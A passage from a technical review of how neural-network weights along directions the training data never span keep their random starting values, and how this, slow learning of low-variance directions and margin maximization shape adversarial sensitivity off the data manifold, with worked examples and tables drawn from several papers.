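| Layers L | Final unused weight from (3, 1) | Final unused weight from (0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.77 |

With more layers, w⊥ shrinks more from the first start and grows more from the second. But adding layers while keeping w(0) the same also changes the size of each layer's initial weights, because every layer in a balanced network starts with norm ‖w(0)‖^(1/L). From (3, 1), the frozen part of the first layer has length 0.56 with two layers and 0.35 with ten. From (0.2, 0.2), the corresponding lengths are 0.38 and 0.62. The final length of w⊥ is this frozen length times ‖w(T)‖^(1−1/L), so when ‖w(T)‖ is close to 1, the final and frozen lengths are nearly equal at any depth. Most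 of the apparent effect of depth in the table therefore comes from the different first-layer starts.

### How realistic a balanced start is

Balance is a strong assumption for a network with one output, because the last matrix is then a single row and balance forces all the first-layer weight vectors to be multiples of one another. Independent random weights don't satisfy this condition. In one experiment, He and colleagues satisfied it by giving all the weights in a layer the same value.

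Arora and colleagues show that training with very small steps and no weight decay doesn't remove the imbalance either, because the difference between the two sides of the balance condition stays constant. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) uses the same conservation law to study two-layer networks that start with a fixed, nonzero imbalance between the layers. *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) derives end-to-end equations for a relaxed form of balance. With larger steps, the imbalance can shrink while the weights oscillate, but *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) reports that it stops shrinking once the weights settle.

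The usual justification for assuming balance is that small random weights are nearly balanced, because both sides of the condition are close to zero. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) treats exact balance as an idealization of small random initialization, and *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) shows that nearly balanced layers keep nearly equal singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions. The approximation works well for weights that grow much larger than their starting values, but frozen components never grow, so the imbalance remains large compared with them.

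As a result, w⊥ can turn as well as change length. In a two-layer linear network with a small random start, let aᵢ be neuron i's starting weight along the direction in which the data first pull the weights. The output weights soon become proportional to uᵢ(0) + aᵢ, so w⊥ turns from the direction of Σ uᵢ(0)ŵᵢ towards that of Σ (uᵢ(0) + aᵢ)ŵᵢ. If both layers start at the same scale and there are many neurons and unused directions, it turns by about 45°. After that, it mainly changes length. The earlier two-neuron example follows the same pattern because both neurons stay active on the training input. Its off-subspace gradient starts at (1, −1) and turns towards (1, 0), completing 31° of the 45° turn before training ends.

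Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that predictions that assume balance held qualitatively in unbalanced networks. But the inputs in their experiments varied in every direction, so there was no off-subspace part to test.

### Hidden layers receive changing inputs

The span argument also works for hidden layers if x is replaced by the activations the layer receives. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) states that in any fully connected layer, the gradient for each neuron's weights is the layer's input multiplied by an error signal from the next layer. A single update therefore lies in the span of the activations the layer receives for the current batch.

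This link between gradients and inputs is strong enough to threaten privacy. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) shows that someone who sees a layer's gradients can, under some conditions, estimate the flat set containing the batch's inputs to that layer.

In the first layer, the inputs never change, so every update lies in the span of the training inputs. In a hidden layer, the activations change as the earlier layers train. They may gain a component along a direction where they previously had none, and the weights along that direction then begin to change. Weights along a direction keep their initial values throughout training only if no training input ever produces an activation with a component along it.

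ReLU also spreads the data over more directions. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and the first layer computes σ(x), σ(x − 1) and σ(x − 2), the activations are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1). These span all three dimensions even though the inputs lie on a line, so the next layer has no frozen direction.

But some weights in later layers can still freeze. If a neuron stays inactive on every training input throughout training, its outgoing weights receive no gradient because its activation is always zero. Its incoming weights don't train either. Moving an input off the subspace may activate the neuron through the frozen component of its incoming weights, and the neuron then sends a signal through outgoing weights that are also still random.

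*How to guess a gradient* (2023) gives some indirect evidence about how much the starting weights matter in trained layers. A trained weight matrix W is its starting value W(0) plus a sum of updates. If δ is the error signal at the layer's output, the gradient with respect to the layer's input is

Wᵀδ = W(0)ᵀδ + a weighted sum of past inputs to the layer.

The paper drops the first term because it assumes that the starting weights are small. In its experiments, the space spanned by the activations captured the gradient better than a random subspace did, across different depths, widths and training epochs. But for the first layer, the dropped term contains all of the gradient outside the activations' span, and doing better than a random subspace doesn't show that this term is small.

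### Weights that stay fixed because the task is simple

Some weight directions in deep linear networks stay fixed even when the inputs vary in every direction. In *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023) study networks with d inputs, r outputs and hidden layers of width d. They whiten the inputs, so the variance is the same in every direction, and start each layer as an orthogonal matrix (one that preserves lengths and angles) multiplied by a small number ε.

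In every layer except the last, training then changes only a 2r-dimensional part of the weight matrix. The other d − 2r singular directions stay fixed. After t steps with learning rate η and weight decay λ, their singular values all equal ε(1 − ηλ)^t, the same decay as for frozen components. With 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, 3,052 directions stay fixed.

*An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2025) explains where 2r comes from in the closely related case of a target matrix of rank r. A pair of input and output directions stays fixed only if the gradient vanishes on both sides. The condition on each side excludes r directions, so at least d − 2r remain.

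In the network with r outputs, these fixed weights belong to input directions that neither the target nor the network's starting function uses. The last layer removes their contribution at initialization and throughout training, so unlike frozen components off the data subspace, they don't make the output respond to irrelevant input changes. When the network has d outputs and the target has rank r, the fixed directions do affect the output, but by at most ε^L, which is 0.001 for three layers and ε = 0.1.

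A recent extension to nonlinear networks holds only approximately. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how far each step moves the weights outside a 2K-dimensional part of the first layer, where K is the number of outputs. The theorem requires a smooth activation function, whitened inputs, an orthogonal start and a fixed second layer. In a comparison with 32 inputs and four classes, the remaining directions moved much more in ReLU networks than in networks with smooth activations.

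In experiments on deeper smooth networks, most of the change in each layer's weights stayed in the predicted part under several optimizers, though the share was smaller under Adam and Muon than under momentum. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, Xu and colleagues replaced networks of width 784 with networks restricted to 20 suitably chosen directions. Test accuracy was nearly identical, so the discarded weights weren't needed to classify ordinary images. These experiments didn't measure how either network responded to inputs moved off the data.

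## Data that almost lie in a subspace

Most image data vary at least slightly along almost every direction, so the starting weights along low-variance directions do fade, but very slowly. Training replaces them with weights fitted to chance patterns in the small variation, rather than with zero, and the fitted weights may be larger than the random ones.

### How long the starting value lasts

Suppose each training input is (x, σξ), where x and ξ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ is small. The target g depends only on x. For the linear model f = w_P x + w⊥σξ with the squared loss, one step of gradient descent gives

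w⊥(t + 1) = w⊥(t) − ησ[σ⟨ξ²⟩w⊥(t) + ⟨xξ⟩w_P(t) − ⟨gξ⟩],

where angle brackets denote averages over the training set. If σ = 0, w⊥ never moves. Otherwise it approaches a fixed value w⊥*. In a large training set ⟨ξ²⟩ is close to 1, so each step closes a fraction ησ² of the gap. Once w_P has settled, which takes only about 1/η steps,

w⊥(t) ≈ e^(−ησ²t) w⊥(0) + (1 − e^(−ησ²t)) w⊥*.

The first term is what remains of the random initialization. It falls to 37% of its original size after about 1/(ησ²) steps. The table uses a learning rate of η = 0.1.

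| σ | Steps until 37% remains | Share remaining after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.005% |
| 0.05 | 4,000 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 10,000,000 | 99.9% |
| 0 | never | 100% |

A larger step size η would shorten these times, but gradient descent diverges when η exceeds 2 divided by the largest variance in the data. The influence of the initialization therefore lasts for at least half as many steps as the ratio of the largest variance to σ².

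He and colleagues prove a matching result for deep linear networks with a balanced initialization (their Theorem 2.2). Near the solution w*, the slow directions converge at a rate of order σ², provided that σ is much larger than 1/√N, where N is the number of examples. For L layers, their proof gives a rate of about σ²‖w*‖^(2−2/L), so depth makes no difference when ‖w*‖ = 1. In simulations with two ordinary coordinates and a third that was nearly unused, the time to come within 10⁻⁶ of the final value grew as 1/σ², as predicted.

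The ten-layer network that stalled near the origin for 60,000 iterations used σ = 0.05, and it also shows this delay. After the network left the origin, the weight on the main coordinate converged quickly, but the other weight took another long period to approach its final value.

He and colleagues suggest that stochastic gradient descent may be faster than full-batch gradient descent, because on a small batch the slow directions can have rates of order σ instead of σ². In linear regression, however, the expected leftover shrinks at the full-batch rate, because the step averaged over all random batches is the full-batch step. In their six-layer experiment with σ = 0.05 and batches of 50, the slow weights converged slowly under both methods.

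### What replaces the starting value

The correct value of w⊥ is zero, since the target doesn't depend on ξ. The fitted value w⊥* differs from zero because the training set is finite. Let r be the part of the target that the best linear function of x leaves unexplained, and let s be its root-mean-square size. Then w⊥* is approximately ⟨rξ⟩/σ. Since r and ξ are independent, their average product over N examples has typical size s/√N, which gives

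typical size of w⊥* ≈ s/(σ√N).

Theorem 2.1 of He and colleagues gives the corresponding bound for linear networks of any depth, with any number of unused directions. If the noise is Gaussian and N is large enough, then with high probability the fitted component has length at most C/(σ√N), where C depends on the target and on the distributions of the inputs and noise. The number of examples needed to keep this component below a given size therefore grows as 1/σ².

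With σ = 0.05 and N = 10,000, σ√N is 5, so the scale of the fitted component is 0.2. Gradient descent takes about 400/η steps to reach it.

The constant is small when the target is almost linear. If the nonlinear part of the target never exceeds δ, the bound is proportional to δ. In one of their examples, the target is x + 0.1 sin(πx), σ = 0.1 and N = 10,000. The fitted component is 0.0066, and the estimate above gives a typical size of 0.0044. In classification with targets of +1 and −1, s is usually much larger, because a linear function of varied inputs can't equal ±1 on all of them.

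### When longer training increases the sensitivity

Suppose w⊥ is initialized from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.036, the usual scale for d = 784, and let s = 1. The table shows the typical size of w⊥ during training for σ = 0.05 and η = 0.1.

| Steps | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 400 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| 4,000 | 0.127 | 0.042 | 0.018 |
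| 40,000 | 0.200 | 0.063 | 0.020 |

Longer training roughly halves the off-subspace weight with a million examples, but makes it more than five times larger with 10,000, even though little of the random initialization remains. At about 314,000 examples, longer training leaves the size of the weight unchanged.

The effect adds up over many directions. With 752 nearly unused directions and 10,000 examples, the off-subspace part of the weight vector grows from a length of 0.98 to about 5.5. If the output is 1, the flip distance in these directions falls from 1.0 to 0.18, so the model goes from moderately sensitive to them to very sensitive.

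This is hard to detect with ordinary test inputs. Their components in the unused directions are small and rarely line up with the weights, so the fitted part typically shifts the output by only 0.05 × 5.5, or about 0.27. In general the shift is about s√(ℓ/N), which doesn't depend on σ. Halving σ would halve the flip distance without changing the average test error.

He et al. recommend stopping early when σ√N is much less than 1 and the target is far from linear, because the fitted component would then be large. They advise against stopping early when σ√N is large and the target is nearly linear, because the fitted component is then smaller than the random one it replaces.

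### Adding noise on purpose

If a dataset is exactly flat in some directions, adding noise along them makes the frozen weights trainable. Each noisy copy keeps the label of the original point, so training pushes the network to keep its output constant along these directions. He et al. describe this as training towards an extended target function that is constant along every direction normal to the data.

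Their analysis fixes the noise in advance, one draw per example, so a small training set leads to the same overfitting as before. Drawing new noise at every step avoids this overfitting in a linear model. The average gradient on w⊥ is then σ²w⊥, exactly as with weight decay of strength λ = σ². w⊥ decays towards zero, apart from jitter that shrinks with the step size, but this still takes about 1/(ησ²) steps. Noise with σ = 0.022 has the same average effect on w⊥ as weight decay of 0.0005.

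He and colleagues tested fixed noise in ReLU networks, again measuring the average squared change in output when inputs move along the unused coordinates. This quantity falls as 1/(σ²N) for linear networks, but in the ReLU networks it fell roughly as 1/(σ²N^b), with b between 0.33 and 0.46. The exponent b tended to be slightly higher in deeper networks and showed no clear trend as the number of unused directions rose from one to ten.

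Reducing the squared change tenfold takes ten times as many examples in a linear network but about 300 times as many when b = 0.4. However, the networks trained for a fixed number of passes, so larger datasets also meant more steps, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more steps.

In principle, adding noise only in the unused directions doesn't reduce accuracy, but this requires knowing which directions are unused. Someone who doesn't know them has to add noise to every coordinate, including those that determine the label. In linear regression with inputs of variance 1, noise with standard deviation σ = 0.05 shrinks the fitted slope by about 0.25%, while σ = 0.5 shrinks it by 20%.

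For general targets, He and colleagues find that noise in every coordinate adds a squared error of order σ² on the data subspace, so more noise lowers accuracy on the data but makes the output more stable away from the data. Balancing σ² against 1/(σ²N^b) gives a combined error that falls as N^(−b/2). With a hundred times more data, this error falls by a factor of 10 in a linear network but only 2.5 when b = 0.4. On curved data, too much noise can also move points from different parts of the manifold to nearly the same position even though their labels differ.

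### Low-variance directions that carry information

So far, the low-variance directions have carried no information about the label. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026) study low-variance directions that do. They argue that gradient descent learns these directions too slowly, which leaves some inputs close to the decision boundary. The proofs and figures discussed here come from the preprint, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024).

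Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. Whether the animal has a beak distinguishes the two in these cases. They call wing length an "on-manifold" feature and the beak an "off-manifold" one. "Off-manifold" here means low variance, whereas in the 2024 paper on the dimension gap by Haldar and colleagues it meant directions orthogonal to the signal.

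In the mathematical version, each class is spread uniformly over a box. The boxes have side l along p high-variance coordinates, where they overlap by 2k, and they don't overlap along the low-variance coordinates. A fraction ν = (2k/l)^p of each class therefore lies in a region where the label can be determined only from the low-variance coordinates. (The preprint has k instead of 2k.) With p = 14, an 80% overlap along each high-variance coordinate gives ν of about 4%.

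Within each class, the standard deviation is σ∥ along the high-variance coordinates and σ⊥ along the others. Haldar and colleagues analyse logistic regression and a two-layer linear network, with the weights confined to a bounded region so that the logistic loss has a minimum. For the two-layer network, training alternates between the layers, with an extra step that keeps the columns of the first weight matrix orthogonal. The results are the same for both models:

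- To bring the weights within δ of their best values, the number of steps is of order log(1/δ) for the high-variance coordinates and (σ∥/σ⊥)² log(1/δ) for the low-variance ones.
- The loss falls quickly to a threshold of order ν log 2. Going below it takes on the order of (σ∥/σ⊥)² times as many steps.

The threshold reflects the overlap region, where a classifier using only the high-variance coordinates can do no better than chance, which gives an average loss of log 2 per example. There is no slow phase if the classes don't overlap. When σ∥ is 20 times σ⊥, the slow phase takes about 400 times as long.

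The theorems state these times as lower bounds, but the proofs only show that this many steps are enough. The stated times also leave out the gap between the class averages, which speeds up learning. If every bird had a beak value of +1 and every insect −1, σ⊥ would be zero and the stated time infinite, yet gradient descent would learn the beak's weight quickly. Learning is slow only if the feature's overall spread, including the gap between classes, is small.

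### What a better margin means in a linear model

A small example shows how slow learning affects the flip distance. Suppose 90% of inputs are at (1, 0.1) or (−1, −0.1), and the other 10% are at (0, 0.1) or (0, −0.1). The label is the sign of the second coordinate. The first coordinate is zero for the 10% group, so only the second can classify those inputs. Logistic regression starts from zero weights with learning rate η = 1.

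| Steps | Weights | Flip distance, ambiguous inputs | Flip distance, other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | (4.4, 0.9) | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | (6.5, 4.9) | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | (7.9, 22) | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | (8.5, 46) | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The model classifies every input correctly from the first step, but the flip distance of the ambiguous inputs keeps growing long afterwards. Haldar and colleagues call this the "illusion of convergence". Random initialization doesn't contribute to this, because both weights start at zero.

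Longer training also moves the boundary closer to the other 90% of inputs. Accuracy against a perturbation of length 0.05 rises from 90% after 100 steps to 100% after 1,000, but accuracy against one of length 0.3 falls from 90% after 100 steps to zero after 100,000. A linear boundary can't be far from both groups, and no boundary can be more than 0.1 from all the ambiguous inputs. A nonlinear network can bend its boundary to stay near the middle of the gap between the ambiguous inputs and far from the rest, but the theorems don't cover such networks.

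### Long training, second-order methods and batch normalization

Gradient descent is slow here because it uses one step size for every direction. Newton's method, a second-order method, also uses the curvature of the loss and takes longer steps in directions where the curvature is small. Haldar and colleagues use KFAC, which approximates this correction layer by layer with less computation.

They trained convolutional networks on ordinary images and attacked them with projected gradient descent (PGD), which could change each pixel by at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they compared the Adam optimizer with Adam combined with KFAC over 1,000 passes through the training data, averaging ten runs. The training loss was close to zero after about ten passes, but accuracy under attack kept rising at every attack strength, and rose much faster with KFAC.

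| Dataset and optimizer | Passes | ε | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Adam with KFAC | 1,000 | 0.3 | about 80% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Adam with KFAC | 1,000 | 0.3 | about 40% |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 4,000 | 8/255 | about 60% |

For comparison, Haldar and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 3.5% for a normally trained MNIST network at the same ε. On CIFAR-10, they cite 0% for normal training and 47% for training on adversarial examples. They didn't test KFAC on CIFAR-10 because they had only one GPU.

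These gains may be partly an artefact of the attack. Each PGD step changed a pixel by at most 2/255, with just enough steps to reach the perturbation limit. On CIFAR-10, the attack took only four steps from a single start. Long training also makes the outputs very large, so the loss on a correctly classified image is almost zero and rounding errors can spoil the gradient that PGD follows. PGD can then fail even when an adversarial example exists nearby.

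*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that some networks trained with TRADES, an adversarial training method, had much higher accuracy under PGD than under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, possibly because PGD relied on misleading gradients. Haldar and colleagues used only PGD, so their finding that a normally trained network beats adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10 needs testing with stronger attacks before we can attribute it to a better boundary.

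With batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activations using the average and spread of the current batch, accuracy under attack no longer rose with longer training on any of the three datasets. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency of batch-normalized networks to give all training examples the same margin instead of maximizing the smallest margin. They didn't test this explanation directly, and the published version calls the result an "auxiliary empirical finding".

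They also offer an explanation of why training on adversarial examples works. The perturbed images spread out around the original data in every direction, which increases the variance in the off-manifold directions and speeds up learning there. Adding noise to the images has the same effect.

### Leftover weights and missing weights

The formula for w⊥(t) shows how this claim differs from the claim about frozen components. The first term, e^(−ησ²t)w⊥(0), is what remains of the random initial weight. It causes harm when the direction is useless and the correct weight is zero. In the second term, the factor 1 − e^(−ησ²t) is the share of the fitted weight that training has supplied so far. If the direction is useful, the harm comes from this share being small. The two claims lead to different predictions about remedies.

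| Change | Useless direction | Useful direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start from zero | Removes the leftover weight | Doesn't speed up learning |
| Remove the direction from the data | Removes the sensitivity | Discards information about the label |
| Train longer | Replaces the start with fitted noise | Brings the weight closer to its best value |
| Apply weight decay | Shrinks the unwanted weight | Also shrinks the wanted weight |

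In linear regression, weight decay of strength λ reduces a useful weight to σ²/(σ² + λ) of its correct value. With λ = 0.0005, that fraction is 83% for σ = 0.05 but only 17% for σ = 0.01.

Second-order methods help in useful directions, but they may do harm elsewhere by fitting noise. Newton's method reaches the minimum of the squared loss in one step, which includes fitting the noise. With 10,000 examples and σ = 0.05, that step would increase the typical size of w⊥ from 0.036 to 0.2.

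Haldar and colleagues didn't vary the starting weights, so their results don't show how much of the early fragility came from leftover weights. They cite work in which reducing the dimension of the data with PCA failed to make models robust. This fits their view that some low-variance directions are useful, but we would see the same result if short perturbations within the remaining directions were enough to flip the label.

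## Does initialization still matter after long training?

Under the logistic loss, the trained weights keep growing, so the frozen components make up a shrinking share of their total size. In their 2024 paper on the dimension gap, Haldar and colleagues therefore conclude that leftover starting weights can't be the main reason trained networks are fragile off the data manifold. They attribute the effect that Melamed and colleagues describe to short training and large starting weights, and argue that networks learn most of their off-manifold sensitivity from the data.

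### The limit contains no starting weights

The objection rests on a theorem about homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. For a ReLU network with L layers and no constant terms, that power is L. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, follow such a network from the moment it classifies every training example correctly. The loss then falls to zero and the length of the full weight vector θ grows without limit. Any limit of the direction θ/‖θ‖ satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions of this problem:

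minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to qₖ ≥ 1 for every training example,

where qₖ is the output on example k times its label. For the two-layer network, the conditions on the first layer are

wᵢ = Σₖ λₖ yₖ uᵢ σ′(wᵢ · x⁽ᵏ⁾) x⁽ᵏ⁾, with every λₖ ≥ 0.

Each wᵢ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so its part in P⊥ is zero.

The orthogonal weights never move, but divided by the length of θ, they converge to zero. Haldar and colleagues write, less exactly, that the weights themselves converge to zero. Melamed and colleagues' theorem is compatible with Lyu and Li's because the first covers any finite number of steps and the second describes the limit. For ReLU networks, Lyu and Li's proof also requires infinitely small steps.

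The objection also depends on the loss. Take the earlier model with training inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0), starting weights (0.1, 0.5) and η = 0.1. With the squared loss, the first weight settles at 1, so the frozen weight stays at 45% of the total length and the flip distance along it stays at 2 forever. With the logistic loss, the first weight keeps growing:

| Steps | First weight | Frozen share of the length | Flip distance in the unused coordinate |
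|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 22% | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 7% | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.5 | 4% | 23.0 |
| 100,000,000 | 16.1 | 3% | 32.2 |

### How slowly the frozen share falls

The first weight in this example is close to log(t), where t is the number of steps times the step size. The flip distance doubles when log(t) doubles, which requires squaring t. It is 13.8 at t = 1,000, so it doesn't double until t = 1,000,000.

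In high dimensions, the frozen part of the weight vector starts out much larger than the part that training has to build. Suppose a linear model with d = 784, ℓ = 752 and β = 1/28 learns a single example of length 28 with η = 0.01. After 10,000 steps the output is about 11, which requires a weight component of length only 0.4 along the example. The frozen component has length 0.98, about 90% of the weight vector's length. That share is still 85% after a million steps, and it takes more than 10¹⁹ steps to fall to 50%.

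Real datasets are harder to separate, which speeds this up. If every linear boundary comes within a distance γ of some training input, an output of 11 on every input requires trained weights of length at least 11/γ. For γ = 2, that length is at least 5.5, so the frozen share is at most 18%.

Training both layers of a two-layer network slows the change in flip distance. By the chain rule, ‖wᵢ‖² and the squared output weight uᵢ² grow at the same rate when the steps are very small. The frozen part of wᵢ doesn't change, so all the growth in ‖wᵢ‖² comes from the trained part pᵢ. Therefore uᵢ and pᵢ grow together, and since their products must grow like log(t), each grows like √log(t). The off-subspace flip distance also grows like √log(t), so doubling it requires raising the training time to the fourth power.

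The same reasoning applies to deeper networks. Lyu and Li prove that the total weight length of an L-layer network grows like (log t)^(1/L). If every layer grows at this rate, so does the off-subspace flip distance. Once the direction of the trained weights has settled, the table shows how much training it takes to double that distance.

| Trained layers | Growth of the flip distance | Training time to double it from t = 10⁴ |
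|---|---|---|
| 1 | log t | 10⁸ |
| 2 | (log t)^(1/2) | 10¹⁶ |
| 5 | (log t)^(1/5) | 10¹²⁸ |

The first row covers linear models and the two-layer network with fixed output weights in Melamed and colleagues' theorems.

Increasing the step size during training can avoid the wait. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST with a step size that grew as the loss fell. After 9,000 passes through the data, the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, which requires every training example to have an output margin above 1,800. With a constant step size, the number of steps needed to reach that loss would have nearly 800 digits. They report noticeably better robustness on both training and test images. A shrinking frozen share could explain this, but so could a better decision boundary within the data, and they didn't separate the two.

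### A trace of the start in a two-neuron network

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, prove a similar slowdown for ordinary gradient descent on a ReLU network. Their network has one input coordinate and two neurons with constant terms:

Φ(x) = σ(w₁x + b₁) − σ(w₂x + b₂).

A model learns two examples, x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1. The best boundary is at zero, a distance of 1 from both. From almost every starting point that already classifies both examples well, gradient descent approaches this boundary, but the remaining gap shrinks only like 1/log(t), where t is training time.

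The cause is a frozen component of a kind that the span of the whole dataset doesn't reveal. Once each neuron is active on only one example, the first neuron receives equal updates to w₁ and b₁, so w₁ − b₁ stops changing. In the second neuron, w₂ + b₂ stops changing. The boundary lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator tends to half the sum of the two frozen quantities, while the denominator grows like log(t). The data here span the entire input space, but each neuron trains only on the inputs that activate it, and those inputs can leave some of its weights unused.

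For example, let w₁ start at 2.8, w₂ at −0.2 and both constants at zero. The boundary starts in the best place, but training first moves it to about 0.21, because the two neurons learn at different speeds, and then slowly brings it back. With small steps, it is at 0.15 when t = 1,000, 0.08 when t = 10⁶ and 0.04 when t = 10¹².

Smorodinsky and colleagues also ran 10,000 trials with standard random weights. The network learned both examples in about a quarter of them, and in roughly a tenth of those the numerator settled at 1 or more. In those cases, coming within 0.01 of the best boundary takes more than 10⁴⁰ steps. They rightly call this rate prohibitively slow, but its practical effect in this example is modest, because the distance from the boundary to the nearer training point is always at least 79% of the best possible.

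### Clusters that carry their own shifts

Haldar and colleagues propose a cause of off-manifold sensitivity that doesn't fade with training. In their cluster model, each input is the sum of a signal in r shared directions, its cluster's random shift and a little noise. Each of the k clusters has one label, and the shifts have variance τ² in every coordinate. The dimension gap, g = d − r, is the number of off-manifold directions.

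The shift is the same for every member of a cluster, so it identifies the cluster, and therefore the label, but doesn't distinguish between members. The off-manifold part of the KKT formula is a weighted sum of the shifts and the noise, so the network learns weights outside the signal directions even if it starts from zero. Haldar and colleagues call these weights "volatile biases" because they act like an extra constant for each cluster on ordinary data, but an attacker can change their contribution.

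Their Theorem 4.2 bounds the perturbations that flip the label of a typical input after training has converged. Let c be the fraction of clusters that belong to the smaller class, and let S = τ√g be the typical length of the off-manifold part of a shift. Up to constant factors, the bounds are:

- off-manifold: r / (cS√k)
- within the signal directions: √r / (c√(k(2 + τ²)))

The off-manifold perturbation is a sum of the shifts, each signed by its cluster's label. Its bound grows without limit as S goes to zero. Without shifts, the data contain no off-manifold direction for the network to learn (apart from noise), so any remaining sensitivity must come from the starting weights.

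As the dimension gap g grows, the largest change to any single coordinate in the off-manifold perturbation shrinks roughly like 1/√g, because the perturbation spreads over more coordinates. Its total length levels off, although the theorem is often read as showing that it becomes arbitrarily small. For r = 100 and small τ, the off-manifold bound is about 1.4 times the bound within the signal directions when S = 10, and 14 times when S = 1. Both are upper bounds, so they don't show which attack is easier, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the off-manifold one is shorter.

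With the constants as printed, the assumptions can't all hold unless the signal has more than 40 million dimensions, so the evidence for data of ordinary size comes from simulations.

Haldar and colleagues drew 1,000 points with 100 signal dimensions and trained a two-layer ReLU network with 2,000 neurons for 1,000 full-batch steps. They measured how strong an attack was needed to reduce accuracy to 10%. As the ambient dimension grew, weaker off-manifold attacks were enough, and less of the unrestricted attack lay within the signal directions. With the ambient dimension fixed at 2,000, networks became more robust as the number of signal dimensions increased.

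They then repeated the first simulation with starting weights 100 times smaller, and again with weight decay of 0.1. Either change made the network slightly more robust, but it remained about as vulnerable to off-manifold attacks. This is their best evidence against leftover initial weights as the cause, because weight decay of 0.1 with η = 0.1 shrinks a frozen component to 0.7% of its initial size over the 500 steps they used.

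The difference between the datasets can explain why smaller initial weights helped much more in Melamed and colleagues' experiments. Their data had no shifts outside the subspace to learn from, so the initial weights were the only source of off-subspace sensitivity.

### Padded and enlarged images

Haldar and colleagues also tested real images by adding grey borders to MNIST digits, which leaves all distances between images unchanged. A border three pixels wide increases an image from 784 to 1,156 pixels. They trained convolutional networks on images with different border widths, 30 times per width. Wider borders made the networks easier to fool, and the length of the perturbation needed fell at first and then levelled off. Fashion-MNIST showed the same pattern for attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

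The paper presents these results as support for its theorem, but the border doesn't fit its model well. The border pixels have the same value in every image, so they don't differ between clusters. Weights left over from initialization explain the result more directly. The 372 new pixels add at most one direction to the span of the data and leave at least 371 new directions unused. With the 65 pixels that are always black, at least 436 of the 1,156 directions are unused. In a linear model that starts at β = 1/√d, the flip distance for an output of 1 would drop from about 3.5 to 1.6. An attacker can also make grey pixels lighter or darker.

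The levelling off doesn't favour either account, because it occurs in both once most directions are unused. For leftover weights, the flip distance is proportional to √(d/ℓ). In Haldar and colleagues' theorem, the bound is proportional to √(d/g) if the shifts keep the same total length as d grows. Varying the starting weights on the padded images would have helped to distinguish the accounts, but Haldar and colleagues varied them only in the simulations.

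In their third test, they trained networks to tell dogs from churches at resolutions of 64 × 64, 128 × 128 and 320 × 320 pixels. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, and those trained at higher resolution were more vulnerable. But the attack capped how much each pixel could change, so its perturbations could be five times as long at 320 × 320 as at 64 × 64, and vulnerability would have risen even if the flip distance had stayed the same.

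A larger study has the same difficulty. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on three image collections, using four architectures, four training or defence methods and four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. They measured the average squared change per pixel needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, this average fell about 6-fold on photographs of food, 15-fold on seeds and 23-fold on AI-generated pictures.

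Over the same range, the number of pixels grew 39-fold. Multiplying the change per pixel by the number of pixels shows that the perturbations became 1.3 to 2.6 times as long. The images became 6.25 times as long. Flip distances therefore rose in absolute terms but fell relative to the size of the image.

The number of first-layer weights can't be the whole explanation. One of the four architectures uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, which resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels before processing it. Its first layer was the same at every resolution, yet the change needed per pixel still fell by factors of 6.5 to 26. This may be partly because an attacker working on a 64 × 64 picture can make only coarse changes to the enlarged version that CLIP receives. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or from the networks.

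### Networks that are fragile at the limit

Even if training ran forever and erased every effect of initialization, the network might not be robust. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that maximizing the margin can itself produce non-robust two-layer ReLU networks.

Their training set has n inputs of length √d that are nearly at right angles to one another, with a fixed share of each label. If n is small enough compared with d, every KKT solution has a perturbation of length about √(d/n), up to a constant factor, that flips the label of every training example. The perturbation is a multiple of

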